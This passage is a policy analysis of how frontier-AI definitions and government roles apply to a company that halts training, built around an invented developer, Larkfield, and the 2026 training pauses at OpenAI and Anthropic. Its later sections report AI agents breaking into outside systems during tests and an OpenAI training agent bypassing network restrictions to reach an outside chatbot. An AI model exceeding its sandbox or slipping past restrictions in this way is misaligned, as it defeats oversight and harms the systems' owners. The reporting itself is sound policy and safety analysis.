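The Forum's review requirement is narrower than the Seoul commitments, which can also oblige a company to stop developing a model. The Forum asks only that a review be able to hold up deployment, so a company whose reviewers could block a release but not stop a training run would meet the criterion. Stopping training as well would not count against a company under this criterion.

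Members' dues came to $2 million in the Forum's first financial year and made up almost all of its income. That is a small sum for companies of this size, so the dues are unlikely to stop any of them from joining or make any of them leave.

### Do the criteria apply after admission?

One of two possible readings of the Forum's wording is that its criteria bind members for as long as they belong. The membership page sets out what "member firms must" do, and the present tense suggests a continuing requirement. On this reading, a member that withdrew its safety guidelines after joining would no longer meet the criteria.

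The evidence better supports treating the criteria as conditions for admission than as continuing requirements. On the same page, the Forum uses them to describe the members it seeks "to admit". In its tax return, the Forum paired the new criteria with an application process "for new members". Most of the criteria require a company to provide evidence, which an applicant does once, and the Forum has published no timetable for providing it again. Only the funding commitment has a stated length. None of the titles on the Forum's list of publications suggests a review of whether members' models still meet the definition.

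If the criteria apply only at admission, just two companies have had to meet them. The four founders were members before the Forum wrote the criteria, and only Amazon and Meta have joined since.

The Forum probably applies the capability criterion only when a company joins, and expects members to keep meeting the safety criteria without formally checking that they do. This is an inference from a short web page, and the Forum's directors could take a different view if a member's position became awkward.

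### No published way to end a membership

Neither the membership page nor the tax return contains a rule for ending a membership, such as an expiry date, a procedure for expelling a member or a notice period for resigning. The three-year minimum limits how soon a company can stop paying, but it doesn't guarantee membership for that long, and the Forum doesn't explain what happens afterwards.

The Forum is a Delaware corporation, and its bylaws would be the natural place for such rules, but the copy of the tax return doesn't include them. The Forum answered the form's question about public access to its governing documents by saying that it had spent its first year developing them and had added information about eligibility and governance to its website.

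The Forum may still be able to remove a member without a published rule. Its bylaws may well allow a vote on expulsion, as those of many associations do, and if they don't, the members could presumably amend them. A member whose models have fallen behind doesn't automatically lose its place on a known date, but its rivals might decide to remove it under rules that outsiders can't read.

### A seat on the board

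The tax return describes a single class of voting members, each with the right to appoint one director. It lists five voting directors at the time, apparently one from each founding company plus Meserole. The right to appoint a director doesn't depend on how strong a member's models are, so a company that falls behind the others keeps it for as long as it remains a member.

The board oversees a fairly broad programme. Meserole told Congress that the Forum had allocated more than $10 million to research on AI security and evaluation. The Forum has also published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports on topics such as safety thresholds, third-party assessments and the measurement of training compute. These publications may be a more useful form of influence than they look, because regulators writing rules about compute or safety frameworks need some account of good practice to start from,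 and members' staff take part in the Forum's working groups.

In May 2024 the Frontier Model Forum promised an advisory board, with members from a variety of backgrounds, to help guide its strategy. In its current description of its governance, the Forum mentions only the executive director and the operating board of member representatives. An advisory board could have included a company that had left the frontier or never reached it.

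### Information that rivals share

Members also belong to an agreement on sharing safety information, which the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* made public in March 2025. It covers three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities in models, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards)
- threats, such as attempts to steal or tamper with a model
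- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as skill in making biological weapons

Members share information voluntarily, so each receives only what the others choose to pass on. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. The Forum's *Progress Update* reported in February 2026 that members had exchanged vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also provides legal arrangements intended to keep these exchanges within antitrust law, which limits what competitors may tell one another.

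This benefit would probably be the hardest to replace. A company that still serves its models to the public has to defend them against new attacks even if it has stopped training, and its rivals may see those attacks first.

At first, the agreement was open only to members. The February 2026 update announced a plan to try sharing information with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies", but didn't define the phrase. By June the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page no longer included the restriction to members, although it didn't announce that the trial had begun. Meserole called the arrangement a "side agreement" to which all members were party, which suggests that it is separate from membership. In principle, then, a company could leave the Forum and stay in the agreement if the other parties were willing.

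### Comments to governments, and the rule against lobbying

The Forum had submitted five public comments by September 2026, all to American government bodies. They covered the misuse of dual-use models, chemical and biological models, the federal AI Action Plan, a draft standard for testing AI, and the security of AI agents. A member can shape these comments through its director and technical staff, and officials may take them as the shared view of six leading companies.

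These comments responded to requests that were open to the public, so a company outside the Forum could have submitted its own. Membership only lets a company take part in a joint submission.

The Forum states that it "does not engage in lobbying", and its tax return is consistent with that. In the section on lobbying, it gave the answer that covers both organisations with no lobbying costs and those that spent $2,000 or less, all of it in-house.

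Informing officials can be hard to distinguish from lobbying them. Meserole told the subcommittee that he would not advocate specific policy measures. He then urged policymakers to strengthen existing channels for sharing information, including one the Forum runs, instead of creating new ones. He also asked for clearer guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law, which would directly help the Forum's members.

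Still, his requests were general, and he didn't ask Congress to pass or reject any bill. A member that wants to change the wording of the FRONTIER Act has to lobby on its own or through another trade association, which it could do without belonging to the Forum.

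## Policy roles given by invitation or agreement

The Frontier Model Forum publishes its criteria for joining, but much of AI companies' access to the US government has no published criteria. Officials choose which companies to sign agreements with and which to invite to meetings, and in 2026 they did both with a small, changing group.

### Testing agreements with the Commerce Department

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests commercial AI models for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025.

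According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*, CAISI made its first agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI. On 5 May 2026 it announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had renegotiated the first two to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change for a White House that had favoured rapid innovation without guardrails.

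Under the agreements described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the companies let CAISI evaluate models before public release. They often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that evaluators can find out what the models can do without them. Staff from other agencies can take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. CAISI can also assess models after release. By May it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

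In return, a company learns what the evaluators found and can improve its product. It also gets regular contact with influential officials, since the Commerce Secretary has made CAISI the industry's main government contact for testing, joint research and developing best practices. But CAISI has that role for the whole industry, including companies without an agreement, and NIST mentions no right to be consulted on policy.

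NIST's announcement doesn't explain how CAISI chose the companies or how either side can end an agreement. Taking part is voluntary, so a company could presumably withdraw. The government can evidently reopen the terms, as it did with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI has no permanent basis in law. Some lawmakers had drafted bills to give it one, but none had passed by May, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. A future administration could close the centre, which would end testing under these agreements.

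### A framework that only some companies could read

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that added a second route, a voluntary review before release of what the order calls "covered frontier models" (PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026)). The White House worked out the details of the review in private, though "covered frontier models" sounds like the start of a definition.

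On 4 August officials discussed the framework with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) also names Microsoft as a participant and reports that the White House had no plans to publish what it had shown the companies.

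Companies that publish their models for anyone to download were unsure whether they could submit them for review, or what that would involve. According to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), some argued that being left out could hurt them, because customers might turn to closed models that seemed to have the government's approval. A small developer can tell whether SB 53 covers it by counting its own training operations, but it had no similar way to tell whether it was eligible for this review.

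The framework reportedly included a 30-day review, during which the developer's own employees would have limited access to the model. This would be a burden for a company in a hurry to release a model. A company that had stopped training would avoid that burden, but it would also have no new models to submit.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump hosted technology executives for lunch at the White House and signed a one-page accord with six of them. The six were the chief executives of Anthropic (Dario Amodei), Nvidia (Jensen Huang), xAI (Elon Musk), Google (Sundar Pichai) and Meta (Mark Zuckerberg), and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The accord is titled "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Trump wants federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

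The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes most of the text. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep the models from hacking into other systems
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks them again
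4. an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems

The accord leaves each company to find its own auditor and doesn't prescribe a testing method (Business Standard's *US AI accord*). It also has no penalties or timetable. Trump called it "morally binding", but it isn't legally binding. The Associated Press noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord or had previously promised to (WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, considered the accord a positive step in many ways but thought it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

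Nobody seems to have chosen the signatories by applying a definition. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a conversation between Zuckerberg and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House. Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, cites Semafor and Politico in reporting that the two men sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. According to Stan, Zuckerberg then talked to Huang about principles the companies might agree on and sent round a draft before the lunch, while Huang gathered support among the guests. Two of Politico's sources said that Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

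The six signatories were the companies whose leaders were invited, saw the draft and were willing to sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names others who attended but didn't sign: Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, and two executives from the software company Palantir. The press accounts don't make clear why Microsoft and Amazon didn't sign. There doesn't appear to have been an entry test that either company could have failed.

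Caution about building new models didn't keep a company off the list either. Amodei had been among the most outspoken in calling for a slowdown. OpenAI had halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns the day before the lunch, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, told CNBC on the day of the lunch that pacing its progress "includes sometimes not training a model" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Read the deal*). Anthropic and OpenAI both signed a text drafted by Zuckerberg, who had distanced Meta from calls to slow down. This is only modest evidence about what would happen to a company that halted training, since neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had given up training frontier models.

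### What the signatories got

At the lunch, Trump suggested that a committee of about ten people would "watch over the whole enterprise", and promised to consult the industry and then name someone to oversee the accord. A signatory might reasonably have hoped for a seat on the committee.

On 4 October he announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson* lists three other leaders:

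- Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering
- Scott Kupor, director of the Office of Personnel Management

All four are federal officials. Companies are involved only as one of the groups the Force will deal with. According to Trump's announcement, quoted in Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the Force will coordinate the government's engagement with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and "Super Intelligence Companies". Trump didn't define that last term, which doesn't distinguish companies that signed the accord from those that didn't. An executive order of 29 September called for a proposed federal definition of "SI" within 60 days, but defining the technology wouldn't by itself settle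 which companies count.

The Force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and on the federal government's role, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. If the 120 days began with the announcement, the report is due at the beginning of February 2027. A company that can shape the report will influence policy, but through its informal standing.

The accord does give its signatories one continuing role, because they agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and best practices as models become more capable. Like a place on the EU code's taskforce, this role comes from signing, but the companies appear to be meeting among themselves, without an official as chair. The role could become more important, because the accord raises the possibility of turning its four layers into law, and Congress might then adopt the standards the companies had agreed on. A signatory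 that stopped training but still ran frontier models would still have reason to attend, since the promised controls cover deployment as well as training.

### Who is on which list

The table compares the main companies across six lists. A plain "yes" or "no" comes from a published list, announcement or report. Under CAISI, "no" means the May announcement did not name the company. The other entries are inferences, because neither California nor the EU has published a list of the developers it covers.

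| Company | Large frontier developer under SB 53 | EU provider with systemic risk | Seoul | Forum | CAISI agreement, May 2026 | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | Probably | Probably | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
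| xAI | Probably | Probably | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Microsoft | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Amazon | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Nvidia | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Cohere, Inflection AI, Magic | Probably not | Unclear | Yes | No | No | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | Unclear | Unclear | No | No | No | No |

The inferences for the first five companies are fairly safe. Their best models very likely took more than 10^26 operations to train, and any model above California's threshold is also above Europe's. xAI is now part of SpaceX, whose revenue counts towards California's $500 million test. Microsoft, Amazon and Nvidia are harder to classify, because each has many times the required revenue but may not have trained a model above 10^26 operations itself. Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models, but that doesn't make it their developer under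 SB 53.

Only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are likely to be on all six lists. If all the lists used the same criterion, such as the ability to train a leading model, the table would have far fewer gaps.

xAI would very probably pass the Forum's capability test. The simplest explanation for its absence is that a company has to apply, and that xAI hasn't wanted to. Membership would commit it to at least three years of funding for an association that its closest rivals founded. It might also have trouble with the Forum's safety criteria, but the Forum hasn't published a decision on any application from xAI, so this is guesswork.

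Nvidia's place in the accord has more to do with its chips and its chief executive than with its models. Every other signatory needs computing power, and Huang helped bring them together. He also has influence with Trump. Lau and colleagues report that after Huang resigned over a personal scandal on 12 November, Trump and Vice President Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to take him back, and that the directors had done so by 23 November. No compute threshold could measure that kind of standing, and Nvidia wouldn't lose it by training fewer models.

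The Seoul list includes small developers because two governments put together a broad group and signing required little of them. The British government's announcement stressed that the first signatories came from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East, a range that a list of the most capable laboratories might not have covered. Signatories pay no dues, and no company has been removed for missing the main deadline.

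Meta's absence from the CAISI announcement is the hardest gap to explain. Tom's Hardware reported that every major US frontier lab was now taking part in government testing, which is true only if Meta doesn't count as one. Yet Meta belongs to the Forum, and its chief executive drafted the accord four months after the announcement. Alibaba and DeepSeek are absent from every list that depends on an invitation or an application. Their nationality probably matters more than their capability, at least in Washington.

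### Anthropic and the two departments

In 2026, two parts of one government treated Anthropic in opposite ways, which makes the company a test of the idea that capability earns access.

In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its restrictions on using its models in autonomous weapons. Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the government six months to phase out Anthropic's tools. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian", and two lawsuits were still unresolved in early May, according to Tom's Hardware.

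The dispute also affected CAISI. Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, gave up his Anthropic equity and moved across the country to run the centre, but lost the job after four days. The Washington Post reported that White House officials had been worried about his ties to Anthropic. Under his successor, Chris Fall, CAISI announced on 5 May that Anthropic's testing agreement was still in force, with new terms.

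The Commerce Department was at least willing to keep its agreement with Anthropic, and to advertise it, while the Pentagon was cutting the company off. The deal appears to have come two months after the Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic, but neither NIST nor MeriTalk dates the renegotiation, so Anthropic might have agreed to the new terms before March.

The Pentagon was a customer and wanted Anthropic's models on terms that Anthropic wouldn't accept, while CAISI wanted to know what the models could do. For CAISI's purpose, a dangerous model is just as worth testing when officials dislike the company that made it, and possibly more so. The day before the announcement, reports emerged that the administration was considering mandatory reviews before release, prompted by Anthropic's Mythos model. This suggests that capability helps explain why officials want to test a company's models, but it did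 not protect Anthropic's contracts or its former employee.

Anthropic may have received the testing agreement because it already had one, rather than because it had a leading model. It had worked with the centre since 2024, and keeping an existing partner is an easier decision than choosing a new one. Since Anthropic had both a leading model and an old agreement, its case can't show which explanation is right. The table suggests that capability alone isn't enough, because Meta had no announced agreement in May. Capability isn't always necessary for a policy role either, since Nvidia is on the accord.

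Which explanation is right would matter to a company that halted training. If officials want access to the most capable models, their interest should fade as the company's models fall behind. If they mostly maintain existing relationships, the company could keep its agreement for years, provided that it still had models worth testing and hadn't quarrelled with the White House. Anthropic did quarrel with the White House but kept a role. By August it was in the meeting about the private framework, and in September Amodei signed the accord alongside the president, while the administration was phasing out Anthropic's products.

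## A company that halts training, tested against each definition

A company that announces a halt may have abandoned a single project or given up making AI models altogether. The definitions treat these decisions differently, so it helps to separate four kinds of halt:

1. A stopped run: the company abandons one training run and carries on with the rest.
2. An end to larger models: it starts no more large runs but keeps fine-tuning the models it has.
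3. An end to all training: it trains nothing further, and its existing models stay on sale.
4. An end to training with models withdrawn: it also takes those models off the market.

One invented company, Larkfield, can serve as the test case for all of them.

- In late 2025 Larkfield finishes a general-purpose model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train. It releases the model in the United States and Europe on 1 January 2026, and customers reach it only through Larkfield's own servers.
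- On 1 March 2026 a rival's better model goes into wide use.
- On 1 June 2026 Larkfield ends all training but keeps selling its model.
- Its revenue is $2 billion in 2026. Customers then move to better models, and revenue falls to $400 million in 2027.

In this hypothetical, Larkfield also earned well over $500 million in 2025, signed the Seoul commitments in 2024 and the EU's code of practice in 2025, and belongs to the Frontier Model Forum.

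### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 took effect on the day Larkfield released its model, so the company owed a transparency report at once. It had used three times the threshold amount of computation, and halting training doesn't change that. Under a literal reading of the Act, it remains a frontier developer indefinitely.

No court has ruled on that reading, but at least one law firm shares it. Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, advises that a company that qualifies because of a model stays subject to the Act for that model, even if its compute use later drops below the threshold. The guide gives no reasons. It also paraphrases the definition in the present tense, as covering a company that trains a frontier model, although the statute says "has trained". Lawyers also have good reason to be cautious when writing advice for clients, as this guide is.

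Larkfield counts as *large* or not based on its revenue the year before. Its 2025 sales make it large in 2026, and the $2 billion it earns in 2026 keeps it large throughout 2027. It earns $400 million in 2027, so it stops being large on 1 January 2028, nineteen months after the halt. It would become large again if its sales recovered.

Larkfield will probably want to rewrite its safety framework when it halts, since much of the old one would concern models it no longer plans to build. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), as enacted, gives a large frontier developer 30 days to publish any material change to its framework, along with a justification. If Larkfield makes such a change on the day of the halt, it must publish the change and its justification by 1 July 2026.

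The Act's ban on false statements about catastrophic risk also limits what Larkfield can tell the public about the halt. If Larkfield announced that it had stopped training because the risks were too great, and then quietly kept training, it would probably break that rule. The Act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith, so an honest announcement would not become unlawful if Larkfield changed its mind a year later.

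From 2028 only the lighter duties remain. Larkfield must still report critical safety incidents, some of which can happen at a company that trains nothing. For example, it would have to report a model that deceived it to get round monitoring in a way that showed a materially higher catastrophic risk, unless this happened in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. Larkfield must also keep for five years the full text of anything it has redacted from a published document. If it redacted part of its report of 1 January 2026, it would need to keep the original until the start of 2031, counting from publication.

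New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, seven months after the halt, and it still applies to Larkfield. The company's 2026 revenue makes it a large developer for 2027, and it operates its model in the state, so it must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the supervising office's costs. The statement would be due for renewal after two years, but by then Larkfield is no longer a large developer.

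In Illinois, Larkfield would owe a disclosure statement for 2027 but would never have to undergo an audit, because the state's requirements for safety frameworks and annual audits begin on 1 January 2028, the day Larkfield ceases to be large. Larkfield could also argue that Illinois law covers only a person who "trains" a frontier model, but that argument would probably fail.

The FRONTIER Act, which Congress has not passed, would also consider Larkfield's development spending. From 1 June 2029, the bill's 36-month window would include only spending after the halt. Larkfield would leave the upper tiers by then unless it had spent at least $1 billion over those three years, mostly on security and evaluation.

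### Europe

Larkfield's model used thirty times the European compute threshold, so the Act presumes that it has systemic risk. The company released it after 2 August 2025 and therefore gets none of the extra time allowed for older models.

Neither the halt nor the rival's release in March 2026 ends Larkfield's duties, which continue for as long as the model is on the market. Larkfield could have disputed the classification only when it notified the Commission in 2025, and it would then have had to argue that a model about to reach the frontier was not among the most advanced. Raising the compute threshold would help Larkfield only if the new figure were at least 3 × 10^26.

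The maximum fine does shrink as Larkfield's turnover falls. At a turnover of $2 billion, 3% is $60 million. At $400 million, it is $12 million, so the alternative maximum of €15 million would apply.

Larkfield's European duties therefore last until it withdraws the model. This conclusion is less certain than the dates under the revenue tests, because the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give the Commission's own interpretation and state that each case will need its own assessment. A court could decide that a model leaves the class once rivals have overtaken it.

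Larkfield also keeps its formal roles in Europe. It is still a provider, so it can remain a signatory of the code and a member of the taskforce.

### Seoul and the Forum

Under the Seoul commitments, Larkfield's released model may stop being covered before the company halts training. The commitments cover models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and by 1 March 2026 Larkfield's model no longer matches its rival's. Nobody is responsible for deciding between this reading and a looser one, in which "the most advanced models" are a leading group and Larkfield's model stays covered until several companies have passed it.

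The halt still matters because, between March and June, Larkfield was presumably training a successor that it expected to reach the frontier. By halting on 1 June, Larkfield gives up the last model its promises clearly covered.

Larkfield stays on the list and may still owe the public an explanation. In the text reproduced by AGORA, signatories promise public updates explaining the reasons for any change in their approach to the commitments. A company that closed most of its safety testing because it had no new models to test would arguably owe such an update.

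Larkfield's model fails the Frontier Model Forum's test from 1 March 2027, nine months after the halt. The test compares a model with others that have been in wide use for at least twelve months, and the rival's model will have been in wide use for that long on that date. The old model would have failed on the same day even if Larkfield had kept training, so the halt didn't cause the failure, but with continued training a newer model might have taken its place.

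Larkfield may still meet the Forum's separate requirement that a member be able to develop or deploy frontier models. On 1 March 2027 it might still have most of its researchers and all of its chips, but its ability to develop a new frontier model would be declining quickly. If its computing cluster took three months to train the last model, and the largest training runs grow fourfold a year, then keeping pace with that growth a year later would take the same cluster twelve months.

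| Start of year | Operations for a comparable run | Time on Larkfield's cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 3 × 10^26 | 3 months |
| 2027 | 1.2 × 10^27 | 1 year |
| 2028 | 4.8 × 10^27 | 4 years |

By 2028 Larkfield would need to buy or rent many more chips before it could plausibly claim to be able to develop a frontier model. It could still cite its experience running a large service for paying customers as evidence that it could *deploy* one.

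Larkfield's membership and its right to appoint a director do not end on any of these dates. But if it joined in mid-2024 and promised the minimum three years of funding, that promise ends in mid-2027, a few months after its model fails the test. Either Larkfield or the other members might then ask whether it should stay.

### If Larkfield had halted differently

If Larkfield had stopped only one run on 1 June, continued with others and released a successor in October 2026, the dates that depend on its falling behind would probably no longer apply. California would require a transparency report for the successor, and Larkfield would have to notify the European Commission about it. The successor would also replace the old model under the Forum's test before March 2027. The abandoned model would never reach the European market, so it would probably bring no duties there. If that model had crossed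 one of Larkfield's own risk thresholds, stopping the run might have been what the company promised in Seoul.

If Larkfield stopped training larger models but kept fine-tuning its current one, it would have more paperwork than if it stopped all training. It would owe California a transparency report each time it deployed a substantially modified version of the model, and it could not tell Illinois that it trains nothing. If a year of fine-tuning added 10% to the original compute, the model's total would reach 3.3 × 10^26 by June 2027.

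However, fine-tuning could keep the model competitive for longer. Suppose Larkfield released an improved version on 1 December 2026 that outperformed everything else in use, and no rival released anything better until 1 April 2027. That version would pass the Forum's test until 1 April 2028, thirteen months longer than the original.

If Larkfield had withdrawn its model on the day it ended training, its revenue would have stopped too. But assuming steady sales, it would already have earned about $830 million by the end of May. That is above California's $500 million threshold, so the state would still treat Larkfield as large throughout 2027 and require it to have a safety framework, even though it trained and sold nothing that year.

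Withdrawal would make more difference elsewhere. Larkfield would not need a disclosure statement in New York if it had no model operating there in January 2027. Its European duties would probably have ended on 1 June 2026, two months before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. Releasing the model as a free download would probably not end those duties. The Act exempts free and open-source models from some documentation duties, but the European Commission notes that the exemption doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

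The date under the Forum's test would stay the same, because a model doesn't have to be on sale to qualify. But once it had no customers, Larkfield would find it harder to show that it could deploy a frontier model at scale. Its place on the EU taskforce would also be in doubt, because it would no longer have a model on the European market.

### Duties and roles side by side

The table gives the results for the original case, in which Larkfield ends all training on 1 June 2026 and keeps selling its model. An asterisk marks a reading that no court or responsible body appears to have confirmed.

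| Instrument | Duties after the halt | Formal role after the halt |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Heavier duties until 1 January 2028; lighter ones with no end date* | None to lose |
| New York's RAISE Act | Disclosure statement and fees for 2027 | None to lose |
| Illinois SB 315 | Disclosure statement for 2027*; no audit | None to lose |
| EU AI Act | Systemic-risk duties while the model is on the market* | Code signature and taskforce seat continue |
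| Seoul commitments | Promises cover none of its models from 1 June 2026, or later on a looser reading* | Signature stays |
| Frontier Model Forum | Funding and participation while it is a member | Seat continues*, though its model fails the frontier test on 1 March 2027 |

Larkfield keeps every formal role it had when it halted training. Its seat at the Forum is the least secure, because the Forum's rules for ending a membership aren't public.

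The table leaves out testing agreements with CAISI and the White House accord, because they have no published definition to apply.

### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both held back training in 2026 because of safety concerns, though for weeks rather than years.

OpenAI's first pause stopped some of its training but not all of it. The pause followed a cyberattack in July, when agents running one of OpenAI's tests of hacking skill broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned run was still on hold at that point, but smaller-scale training continued. The large run restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), while some smaller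 experimental runs were still on hold on 1 September.

Anthropic's pause was narrower. On 30 July it reported that its models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during outside tests. It then paused training in the riskier reinforcement learning environments (the practice tasks used to train its unreleased models) for several weeks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reported on 31 August that most of this training had resumed, though some environments were awaiting staff review or better monitoring. Anthropic also distinguished slowing down within one company, which it had done, from slowing down across the industry, which would need companies and governments to coordinate.

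On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run found a gap in the company's network restrictions and used it to question an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run and decided not to resume training that model. It then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The wider pause became public on 25 September, hours after OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing how its agents had behaved on federal government websites over the summer (Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026)).

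During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape its restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. Training resumed on 1 October, though OpenAI didn't announce this until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said the pause lasted 11 days, as quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. That fits a start on 20 September, when it stopped the first run. If the wider pause began on the day it became public, it lasted only about six days.

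OpenAI also shelved the planned release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, but holding back a release is different from halting training. Shelving the release delays the transparency report that California requires and keeps the model outside the EU's AI Act, but the model could still count as frontier under the Forum's definition.

### Did anything change?

None of these pauses appears to have cost either company a place on a list, a membership or an agreement.

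Under SB 53, both companies' status depends on models they have already trained. Their European duties continued for the models they kept on the market. The Frontier Model Forum had recorded no departures by 10 September, after the summer pauses but before OpenAI's second one. The update log for the Seoul commitments showed no removals as of June, before any of the pauses.

The White House accord is good evidence, and the best there is, that pausing for safety reasons doesn't by itself make officials drop a company straight away. OpenAI signed it on 29 September, four days after its wider pause became public and two days before it resumed training. It gained a new formal role while it was not training its most capable models. Anthropic signed too, a month after describing its own pause.

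OpenAI also kept its informal standing. When it decided in August to delay releasing its Astra model, it "voluntarily informed the administration", a White House official said in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). At about the same time, OpenAI's policy newsletter issue *Pacing our model development* proposed changing SB 53 to require companies to monitor frontier models for potential serious incidents during training and evaluation. Larkfield would have little to do under such a rule, since it no longer trains anything.

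OpenAI's duties also continued. If the escape on 20 September counted as a critical safety incident under SB 53, and OpenAI discovered it that day, the company had 15 days, until 5 October, to report it, whether or not training had resumed. The escape may not have counted, because OpenAI describes the agent as getting round a restriction but not as deceiving anyone.

### Why a few weeks can't stand in for a year

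The pauses were too short to change the result of most of the tests. An overtaken model still passes the Forum's test for twelve months, and the revenue tests are based on sales over a full calendar year. If the compute used in the largest training runs grows fourfold a year, it grows by only about 4% in eleven days. After a year-long halt, a company's latest model would have been trained with a quarter of the compute its rivals were using.

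Officials also had reason to expect OpenAI to start training again. The company announced in September that it would resume once it was confident it had additional safeguards, and it resumed within a week. By the day of the White House lunch, Larkfield would have been four months into a halt with no planned end, and selling a model that a rival had overtaken in March. OpenAI's invitation therefore doesn't show whether Larkfield would have been invited.

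OpenAI expects to have to "hit pause" again, according to the Los Angeles Times, but a series of short pauses wouldn't show how lists classify a company that has really stopped training, or how officials treat it. With four eleven-day pauses in a year, OpenAI could still train its most capable models on the other 321 days. A real test would require a leading company to stay stopped until its best model was well behind.

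## The argument that halting costs a company its policy role

OpenAI and Anthropic came through pauses of a few weeks with their policy roles intact. A company considering a much longer halt might still fear for its say in AI policy. The fear rests on an argument like this one:

1. A company gets a policy role only by meeting a definition of frontier developer, and keeps the role only while it meets that definition.
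2. A company that halts training stops meeting the definition.
3. The role it loses carries influence that it could not keep in any other way.
4. So halting costs the company that influence.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. But the argument assumes that a company must keep meeting the definition to keep its role. If a company has to meet the definition only when it joins, as is probably the case at the Frontier Model Forum, it can stop meeting it later without losing its role.

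Nobody appears to have defended exactly this argument. Anthropic has come closest, but its reasons are more about staying near the front of the field than about meeting any definition of a frontier developer.

### Anthropic's reasons for staying at the frontier

Anthropic used to promise that it would pause alone if necessary. The promise was part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework from September 2023 for managing catastrophic risks. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company promised to stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before they reached the next level on its scale of risk.

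Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, dropped the promise. Anthropic argued that the danger from AI depends on what every developer does, so if one paused while the rest carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said the company that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research, but added that this situation had not yet arisen.

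Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down by itself without regulation.

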